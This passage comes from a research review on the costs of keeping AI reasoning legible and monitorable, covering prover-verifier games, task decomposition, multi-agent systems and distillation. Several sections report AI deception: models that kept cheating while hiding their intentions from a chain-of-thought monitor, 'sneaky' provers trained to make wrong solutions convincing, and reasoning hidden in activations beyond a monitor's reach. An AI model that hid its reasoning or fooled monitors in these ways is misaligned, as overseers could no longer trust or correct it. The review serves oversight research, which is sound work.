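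The tax also reverses when the user suggests a wrong answer, as in one of the tests behind the last row of the table. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points for chain of thought, 29.1 for decomposition in one context and 9.2 for factored decomposition. Subtracting these from the ordinary accuracies leaves 64.7%, 56.5% and 72.6%. Factored decomposition was therefore about 8 points more accurate than chain of thought in this test, although it was 4.2 points less accurate on neutral questions. Users have the wrong idea often enough outside benchmarks that a developer might care about this difference. In the other test, all the worked examples had the answer "A", which made little difference to any of the three methods.

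Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model on four sets of questions, and they were uncertain how the trade-off would change with training aimed at decomposition. They measured how much the model relies on its stated reasoning, but didn't test whether a weaker judge could use that reasoning to catch errors. They also cite earlier work in which researchers used decomposition to get better answers and then trained the original model to give those answers directly. Comparing the scores of 81.8% and 86.0% can't reveal this earlier use of decomposition to improve performance.

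### Keeping reasoning traces monitorable

Recent models write long reasoning traces without special prompting, so researchers now focus more on what developers must give up to keep those traces useful to a monitor. Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for several different tradeoffs.

In the OpenAI monitorability study described earlier, the tax is mainly the extra compute needed to run a smaller model for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured capability by the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, competition maths and competitive programming. At equal capability, the smaller models were generally easier to monitor. A likely reason is that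 a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen where a monitor can't read it.

OpenAI gives no single figure for this tax. It trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model departed from the trend. The comparison ignores how long users would wait for the smaller model to finish, and the capability tests closely resemble the models' training tasks. In two of the company's frontier training runs, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Kirchner and colleagues found that their prover became unintelligible under the same kind of training, but they measured something different. Their contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, while OpenAI tested whether a monitor could predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint. The two results are compatible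 because a trace can mention the hint and still be hard for a person to follow quickly.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts a similar tradeoff in the development of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An early version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. The developers added a reward for sticking to one language, which lowered performance slightly, and kept it because they preferred the readability. This weakens the claim that developers never adopt a method with a tax, although the tax was small and customers also want readable text. Training on examples of worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning improved both readability and performance.

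#### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

Researchers have measured how much performance is lost by rewarding clear reasoning in models small enough for academics to train. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models continue from each point. The model being trained earned a reward whenever a continuation ended in the same answer as its own, whether or not that answer was correct. They trained two models with about 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions and tested them on four sets of logic and deduction problems.

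The table shows percentages averaged over the four test sets. "Hint use" measures faithfulness as how often a model reports using a hint in the prompt when that hint changed its answer.

| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint use | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Reward for traces others can follow | 48.1 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
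| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Followable traces, then fine-tuning on final answers | 53.0 | 68.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Rewarding only followable traces lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Qwen3 and 2.2 on Phi-4, compared with no training. But a developer doing reinforcement learning would otherwise reward correct answers, and compared with that, the tax is 5.9 and 5.3 points. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that the best combined method, in the last row, improves accuracy. This is true relative to the untrained models, but the method is still 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than training for correctness alone.

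These averages give equal weight to test sets of very different sizes. One has 120 questions and another has 3,259, so one answer in the smaller set moves the average as much as about 27 in the larger one. On the largest set, rewarding only followable traces lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen3 and 1.1 for Phi-4. The benefit was also modest, adding 1.5 points to the untrained Qwen3's legibility score of about 93, while training for correctness lowered that score by 2.1. Adding the two rewards together left accuracy below that of the untrained models, because the correctness reward barely improved during training.

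#### Rewarding informative traces in a larger model

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear loss of accuracy from its training method, which it tested on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The method rewards a reasoning trace when the output that follows is much more probable given that trace than given the other traces the model wrote for the same question, so a generic trace that could precede any answer earns almost nothing. The training uses no answer key or monitor, and it limits how far the answer that follows a given trace can drift from what the original model would have written.

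With the looser of two limits on drift, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose from 78.6% to 79.0% on the broader MMLU-Pro and from 77.9% to 80.8% on 60 problems from the AIME maths contest. The AIME gain is within the noise for so few problems, so accuracy probably didn't change much.

Anwar and colleagues' monitorability training made a model's traces longer but did not lower its accuracy. They first trained the model to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. A judge model then scored its traces lower for completeness and clarity, and its accuracy fell too. They describe the effect on performance as slight, but accuracy on AIME dropped from 77.9% to 58.8%. The monitorability training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and reversed about a fifth of the reduction in length. On AIME it recovered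 24% and reversed more than a quarter of the reduction, while accuracy rose to 64.2%. However, in one appendix table, the recovered model's monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond is no higher than the one it reportedly had before recovery. The two scores may come from different grading runs, but the gain in monitorability is less certain than the finding that accuracy did not fall.

In this experiment, accuracy and monitorability fell and recovered together, because both depended on the model writing out enough of its reasoning. A developer who wanted both would need longer traces, and would measure a tax in compute but none in accuracy. Someone who compared the two models at equal length might instead find a tax in accuracy but none in compute.

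#### The cost of leaving the trace alone

*CoT Monitoring* uses "monitorability tax" in another sense, for the benefit a developer forgoes by not putting strong pressure on the trace. The paper added a monitor's judgements of the trace to the reward. Light training of this kind made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating and hid their intentions from the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

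This kind of tax is unusual because it comes from not using a technique that oversight researchers had found to increase capability, at least under light training. A developer who ignored the warning could use the technique to get a more capable model, so a larger tax would mean a larger potential spillover. Reading the tax as a sign of low spillover would therefore be a mistake here, though no one measured whether any developer ignored the warning and used the technique.

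#### Reasoning that never becomes text

The tax could become much larger if models learn to reason at length in their internal activations, which some researchers call neuralese, instead of in text. Keeping reasoning readable would then mean giving up whatever efficiency the hidden reasoning provides. According to *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, technical researchers still need to work out how large those gains, and therefore the tax, are likely to be.

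So far, written reasoning has helped models more than it has held them back. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, rather than to improvements in what they can do without it. A model that writes no reasoning would therefore be the wrong baseline for today's systems, since it would make readable reasoning look like a large gain. The relevant comparison is with a model that reasons just as well in hidden form, which published experiments can't easily make unless someone builds such a model.

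Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. In its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks them to report regularly, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their architectures might allow, so that others can assess the trade-off between performance and monitorability. The audit in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* checked disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against four indicators covering the quality of the traces and how well monitoring works, and none of the three companies reported all four.

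## Experiments that reduced the cost, and what their methods are good for

When OpenAI published its prover-verifier results in 2024, it called narrowing the performance gap between legible and capable models "an important goal for alignment research". One way to test whether this work spills over into capabilities is to ask what a developer with no interest in oversight would gain from each method for narrowing the gap.

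Researchers can reduce an alignment tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to make the solution checkable, by training the constrained model to do both jobs with less loss of accuracy, or by keeping the constraint and applying it to tasks where it helps. These methods differ a lot in how useful they are to a developer who never checks the model's work.

### Adding a translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They used reinforcement learning to train a solver to get correct answers, then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working so that a small verifier can check it.

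Training alternates between verifier and translator as in the original game, and the translator again plays one of two roles. In the faithful role, it earns reward for a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and earns reward for a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one. Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. Their definition of checkability is also looser than that of Kirchner and colleagues, who required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee allow a model to get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the others.

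On 1,024 grade-school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, a difference of one problem. The untrained model got 9.6%. An ordinary prover, which Kim and Lee trained roughly as OpenAI did, got 22.3%, so its tax was about 35 points. It kept 27% of the gain from training for correctness, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment.

A developer who didn't care about checking would gain almost nothing from this repair. Without the translator, the system is just a solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which the developer could have had anyway. The translated solutions might be useful for training other models, but the method doesn't improve the solver. The repair avoids the loss of accuracy but uses more compute. The solver and translator can each write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if their texts are about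 equally long, the system writes twice as much as the solver alone. A developer could reduce the extra compute by translating only the answers that somebody wants to check.

The size of the tax Kim and Lee removed depends on how well they reproduced OpenAI's method, though the 57.0% and 56.9% don't. Their ordinary prover differed from OpenAI's in its models, learning algorithm and verifier loss, and they stopped training it in the fourth round, while the translator had eight. They also point out that the ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of the tax. If so, letting it reason before writing might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without a translator. The models were small and already old when Kim and Lee ran the experiment. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, from 2023, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B.

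It is also unclear how checkable the translations are, because Kim and Lee ran no test with people. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its prompt contains that answer and an instruction to end with it, so this mostly shows that the model can copy. One of their printed examples is a problem about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The solver finds the total by writing out 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation works out that the library lent 126 books today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has essentially the same steps but answers 126. A reader can only tell them apart by doing the missing addition. This is one example, but if it is typical, the translator kept the solver's accuracy partly by leaving work for the checker.

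### Training against a better verifier

Kirchner and colleagues reduced the tax without adding a stage. Their helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds. Since both models restarted from their original weights each round, the gain had to come from the wider range of earlier tricks in the verifier's training data. This probably helped because a better verifier takes longer to fool, so the prover can train longer before the reward stops being a good guide.

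This could help developers who don't care about oversight. When a model is trained against a learned score, as in RLHF, it eventually finds bad outputs that score well. Kirchner and colleagues studied this problem in a variant of their game with no helpful or sneaky roles, where the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its solutions to the verifier's training data and started again. In later rounds, the prover generally trained for longer before its accuracy collapsed, and larger verifiers let it reach a higher peak accuracy.

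In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, the solutions from this variant were no easier for people to judge in later rounds. So the experiment produced a score that is harder to exploit, which any developer might want, but no good evidence that the solutions became more legible.

The value of the finding is less clear. Where there is an answer key, rewarding correct answers directly gives a more accurate model, so the method would improve on current practice only if the verifier still worked without an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this. This repair therefore seems more likely than the translator to spill over into capabilities, but the experiment shows only that there is an opportunity for spillover.

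### Splitting tasks that are too long for one context

Factored decomposition had a tax of 4.2 points in the Anthropic experiment on short questions. There is a general reason to expect such a tax, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out for systems of several agents. (An agent here is a model working on a task or part of one, usually in its own context.) Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass to each other. The messages are computed from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

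I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A single agent could always write the messages itself and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done. So if it uses its context perfectly, splitting the work can't improve on what it could do alone.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on multi-step reasoning questions, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% across the models and datasets, compared with 37.6% for a pipeline that split the question into ordered steps.

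However, real models' answers get worse as the context fills up, a problem called context rot. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes the resulting tradeoff. In its model, a single agent's error rate rises with each step because its context keeps growing, while a fresh agent starts with a short context but loses some information in the handoff.

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with one transaction per step. A step that succeeds with probability q has a loss of −log q, so the losses add up over the task. With the numbers they chose for illustration, step t costs a single agent 0.007 + 0.002t. A new agent for each transaction has a constant loss of 0.0305 per step after the first, of which 0.02 is the handoff. Adding up the losses gives these chances of reconciling the whole ledger correctly:

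| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent for each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

Using the same method, an experimenter would report a tax of about 8 points on ledgers of 10 transactions and a gain of about 17 points on ledgers of 50.

Anchan and Sen then ran a real version of the task with one model and agents that handled five steps each. They measured how the single agent degraded and how much each handoff hurt performance, and predicted that splitting the task would start to outperform the single agent at a depth of 10 steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with a success rate within 9 points of the prediction each time. They tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they confirmed that splitting does better on long tasks but didn't observe the depth at which it overtakes the single agent.

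#### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model work on prompts far longer than its context. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python environment and shows the model only a short description, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, and that code can call a model on any part and store the result. Each call has its own context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same basic operation, in which the model opens a local context for a subproblem and returns only the answer. This operation is very close to factored decomposition.

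Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls. They also tested a version that kept the prompt in a variable but couldn't call other models, which helps show how much of the gain came from splitting the work. The scores are percentages.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Prompt in a variable, no calls | With calls to GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code repositories | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
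| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and aggregating many entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs among many entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The largest gain, from 0.0 to 91.3, is partly due to the baseline's input limit, since those prompts had 6 to 11 million tokens and GPT-5 can take only 272,000. On the first two tasks, separate contexts added only about 4 points to what the variable alone achieved, and OpenCode, a coding agent that read the material from a file, did slightly better than the recursive system. Separate contexts added 20 and 14 points on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every entry or nearly every pair of entries.

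The same system showed both taxes and gains on a benchmark of long reasoning problems. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% overall by itself and 50.6% with recursion. But its maths score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%, while its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%. Some of the gain may come from being able to run code. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the maths score to 32.0%, above its score without recursion. The tax on maths apparently came from splitting the problems badly.

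Training can also make a model better at decomposing tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on the four long-context tasks rose by a median of 28.3%, although the training examples came from unrelated tasks. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how training a model to decompose tasks would affect the alignment tax of decomposition. Because the improvement here carried over to unrelated tasks, it is a general capability gain.

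#### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, into single moves, the smallest possible steps. Each agent saw the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong.

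If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, then the chance of completing s steps with a winning margin of k votes is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose p is 0.999. With k = 1, which means no voting, P is p^s, or about 10^−456 for this puzzle. With k = 3, P is about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

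Voting works because each step is small enough for independent attempts to agree exactly. If each agent had to produce a long sequence of moves, the attempts would rarely match, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. So giving each agent a small, separate piece of the work, which might make the work easier to oversee, also makes the system reliable.

The result is narrower than the title may suggest. The prompt supplied the strategy, and a short program could solve the puzzle. The researchers deliberately tested execution rather than the ability to find a plan. They leave finding good decompositions mostly to future work, although they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

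#### Research with several agents

Anthropic reported a gain from splitting work among agents in a commercial product, Claude's Research feature (quoted in Willison, 2025). A lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents with their own contexts. With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the answers by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed.

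The comparison isn't at equal compute. Anthropic says that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the gain took nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent uses. Tran and Kiela's results suggest that extra computation may explain much of the gain on some tasks. But a single agent can't necessarily use four times the tokens well, since they would all have to fit in its context. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), using several agents shortens the longest context but increases the total token count, because the main agent has to repeat information to the others.

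Splitting work among agents can also make performance much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs across 260 configurations at matched compute. Multi-agent designs did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts. But every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step constrained the next. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%.

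That last pattern fits the Anthropic decomposition experiment, where the model scored 86.0% with ordinary chain of thought. The fit is loose because Kim, Gu and colleagues studied tasks with many rounds of interaction, while the Anthropic questions were multiple-choice. Still, the short questions that oversight researchers chose were about the least likely to show a gain from splitting. The measured tax was real for those questions but is weak evidence of how the constraint could affect performance on other tasks.

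### Whether oversight research produced these gains

Gains from splitting only count as spillover if oversight research contributed to them, and the evidence suggests that it contributed little. Zhang and colleagues present their method as an answer to context rot, inspired by the success of reasoning models. Zhang explained the method to Scientific American by noting that a model does worse on two tasks given together than on each given separately. The paper cites 2021 work on summarising books recursively, by a team that included the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, but only in passing, as an example of a method that works for a specific task.

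Meyerson and colleagues draw on error correction in computing, industry's use of small specialised models and earlier work on why models fail at long tasks. Their 67 references include none of the papers on task decomposition that Kirchner and colleagues cite as related oversight research. They do argue in their discussion that small steps would make AI systems easier to audit and isolate, but they didn't test this. Anthropic likewise explains the design of its research system by the limits of the context window.

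Oversight research may still have influenced the 2025 systems, because ideas can move between teams in a company, or through the field, without anyone citing them. Christiano and colleagues proposed training models on decomposed tasks in 2018. Anthropic published the decomposition experiment in 2023 and built the research system two years later. But splitting a problem into parts is an obvious thing to try, and researchers had used it to improve answers before the 2023 experiment. The 2025 systems would probably have appeared at about the same time without any oversight research.

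This supports the view that capabilities researchers find useful techniques by themselves, at least when the technique is simple. Decomposition turned out to be valuable, so the result doesn't support reading the tax as a sign that decomposition had little to offer. The spillover was probably small because other people had their own reasons to develop the technique.

Follow-up research on decomposition may have more spillover from now on. To remove decomposition's alignment tax, oversight researchers have to work out where to split a task and what each agent needs to know, and developers of long-running agents have the same problem. The decomposition hints that raised GPT-5.2's maths score from 5.6% to 32.0% would help both groups. Checking is also useful to both. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator that checked their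 work limited this to 4.4 times. However, many developers are already working on these problems, so another finding from oversight research might bring a capability gain forward only slightly.

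## Experiments on readable reasoning as teaching material

Legibility training rewards a model for solutions that a small verifier can judge correctly, so it produces many solutions that are meant to be easy to follow. These could be useful for distillation, in which developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If readable solutions made better training data, a developer could get a stronger student from a legibility-trained teacher even though the teacher solves fewer problems. The teacher's alignment tax would then be a poor guide to capabilities spillover.

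A less accurate teacher doesn't necessarily pass on its mistakes, because researchers who have an answer key usually discard wrong solutions before training the student. The tax then mainly affects how many attempts it takes to collect enough correct solutions. Suppose a legible prover solves 60% of problems and one trained only for correctness solves 80%, roughly as in OpenAI's experiment. On 10,000 questions, one attempt each gives 6,000 and 8,000 usable solutions. With four independent attempts per question, the two models would solve 97.4% and 99.8% of the questions at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the questions the legible prover never solves are probably the hardest, which may be the most valuable for training. Even so, the gap in training data could be much smaller than the gap in accuracy. Accuracy scores also don't measure how much each solution teaches the student.

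### Letting weak models continue a strong model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much weak models gain from reading a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school entrance test problems. They cut the traces off at many points and had two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut and answer the question. They call the resulting measure transfer utility and calculate it only from traces that reached the right answer.

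For example, suppose two strong models solve the same problem, and a weak model sees the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each trace. With trace A, the weak model answers wrongly at the first two cuts and correctly at the other three, so A scores 3/5, or 0.6. Trace B skips a step that the weak model can't fill in and gives the answer only in its last line. The weak model answers correctly only after reading all of it, so B scores 0.2. The real measure uses 2% intervals and averages over problems and both weak models.

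A trace that gave its answer in the first line would score almost perfectly on this measure, so Roytburg and colleagues also record where the weak model first gets the answer right and calculate how evenly those points are spread. If the first success always comes at the same cut, the spread is 0. With five cuts, if it comes at 40% for half the traces and at 80% for the rest, the spread is log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

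The table ranks the models on transfer utility (1 is best) and on length (1 is shortest).

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Transfer rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
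| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranks 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and −0.37 after adjusting for length. They conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but don't teach weak ones well.

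That conclusion seems too strong. The rank correlation across the table's 12 rows is only about −0.17, so the reported figure probably counts each model's result on each dataset separately. Even this weaker relationship depends on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, because the correlation across the other ten is about +0.27. With so few models, none of these figures is strong evidence about reasoning models in general. Kimi-K2 is also a clear counterexample to any fixed trade-off, since it ranks first on transfer and ties for third on accuracy.

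Trace length predicts transfer better than accuracy does. Longer traces helped weak models more, with a correlation of +0.68. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers removed everything in a trace from the first appearance of the correct answer onwards, so giving away the answer doesn't fully explain the effect. Developers who train models to reason briefly may therefore be making the traces less useful to others.

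Transfer utility was also somewhat related to how well a weak monitor could check reasoning. The researchers gave the monitor traces containing errors, some natural and some inserted by a larger model. On maths problems, when the monitor flagged an error, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility, with a correlation of about 0.9. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed after adjusting for length, probably because a small model lacks the facts to check graduate-level science, however clear the explanation. So in maths at least, traces that help a weak model finish a problem also seem to help it spot mistakes, as one would hope if legibility training also made solutions more instructive.

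However, the experiment compared models that differ in size, training data and developer. The differences in accuracy can't be attributed to an oversight method, so they aren't alignment taxes. The weak models also only continued the reasoning in the traces and weren't trained on it, so the experiment didn't test whether they could learn to reason without the traces.

### Training a model to explain solutions it already has

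*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a method, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, for training a model to teach and then training student models on what it writes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small model finds so few correct answers to hard problems that it has little to learn from. The teacher instead sees each problem together with its solution and has to write an explanation that connects them.

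The reward comes from a small student model that reads the explanation. It has the form

reward = U − λK

U measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. It combines the average log-probability of the solution's tokens with a penalty for the least probable one. K measures how far the explanation departs from what the student would expect to read next if it had seen only the problem, and λ sets the weight on this term. Because of K, each step has to look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the answer yet. Without it, the teacher could copy the solution into its explanation, which would make the solution very probable but teach the student nothing about how to find it.

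Cetin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on fewer than 17,000 maths and coding problems. They then trained student models on the trained model's explanations and compared them with students trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Another company, Bespoke Labs, had cleaned up the R1 traces. The scores below are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 (another set of competition maths problems).

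| Student size | Training examples | Before training | Taught by the 7B teacher | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 73.2 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 82.9%, far more than the small model could by itself, but its students did worse than the small teacher's in every row. Some of the margins are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, so one extra problem adds 1.1 points. In the last row, the small teacher's student got one more AIME problem right than DeepSeek-R1's student, two more on MATH-500 and about three more on GPQA Diamond. The results with 1,000 examples are more convincing.

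Cetin and colleagues also trained a second 7B teacher from the same starting model, using ordinary reinforcement learning to get correct answers. This is closer to comparing a model with a less constrained version of itself. They trained students on each teacher's traces and then with reinforcement learning. The explaining teacher's student scored 50.5%. The solving teacher's student scored 38.6%, slightly below the untrained model, or 43.9% if GPT-4.1-mini tidied up the traces first. The solving teacher was probably a weak baseline, though, since ordinary reinforcement learning had barely improved the 7B model (from 39.2% to 40.8%).

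These results are good evidence that solving and teaching are different skills, and that a developer can improve a model's teaching without giving it much ability to solve problems. They are weaker evidence about legibility training. The explaining teacher sees the solution, whereas a prover has to find it, so a prover's mistakes and gaps would show up in the training data it produces. The explaining teacher's reward also doesn't require that a reader can reject wrong solutions, which is half of what Kirchner and colleagues mean by checkability, and no one tested whether people could follow its explanations. The explaining teacher also had no alignment tax in the usual sense, because its developers never intended it to solve problems.

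A side experiment by Cetin and colleagues supports using a weak reader to choose training data. Before the teacher's reinforcement learning began, they had it write 16 explanations per problem. They ranked these by the reward, which favors explanations that help a small model recover the solution without surprising it, and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89. This gives some reason to think that transfer utility would predict distillation results, though all the explanations here came from a single model.

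Cetin and colleagues came up with the idea of training a strong writer against a weak reader because they wanted cheaper and better distillation. Their discussion of related work covers reinforcement learning and distillation but not oversight. If capabilities researchers are already optimising for readers who know less than the writer, legibility research done for oversight may add little to distillation, even if legible solutions turn out to teach well.

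### Readable traces that teach worse

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four student models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on different kinds of reasoning about the same questions. A question might ask, for example, which employer a person had worked for while also working somewhere else. Each question came with a list of facts that contained the answer. The kinds of reasoning were DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the traces, and short traces from a rule-based program, which named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact.

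Students trained on the raw R1 traces were the most accurate in three of the four cases. The researchers also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The raw R1 traces scored lowest on every measure of readability, at about 3.3 to 3.5. The rule-based traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9 and were much less tiring to read, but produced the least accurate students. The summaries and explanations were in between on both readability and student accuracy.

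A readable trace can therefore be poor teaching material, but the traces differed in more than readability. The rule-based traces that the smaller models learned to write were only about 45 tokens long and left out how to search for the answer. R1's traces were long and included much more of the work. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces helped weak readers. The same could be true for students, and the result would then be about how much of the reasoning a trace contains.

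The raters also had a different task from the people who tested OpenAI's prover. They said whether they could follow the reasoning, but didn't have to check whether it was correct. A short trace that quotes one fact is pleasant to read even if it is the wrong fact. Legibility training aims for solutions that expose errors, and it might well keep steps that a reader finds tedious.

Correct traces weren't reliably more useful either. Bhambri and colleagues trained some students on rule-based traces that named the wrong type of question and quoted the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. On the employer-style questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student got 63.9% right after training on these incorrect traces, 60.3% after training on answers alone and 52.9% after training on correct traces. But on questions that people had typed into Bing, the same model did best with correct traces,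 at 26.3%, against 20.3% with incorrect traces and 3.4% with answers alone. The researchers suspect that students learn the form of a trace and ignore much of its meaning. If so, training a teacher to write solutions that a verifier can confirm would improve a quality that students hardly use, at least in question answering, the only area the researchers tested.

A shorter paper on the same comparison, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), recommends using reasoning traces only to improve performance and producing explanations for people separately. Kim and Lee's translator does something similar for verification. A developer who followed this advice would distil from the solver's unpolished reasoning and use the translated solutions only for checking, so those solutions would have little value as training data.

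#### Rewriting a trace without losing its content

Traces can also be readable and informative but bad for training student models. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for companies to show users a model's reasoning without letting competitors copy its abilities. The method removes the model's remarks to itself, such as "hmm" and "wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it, as a textbook states a theorem before its proof.

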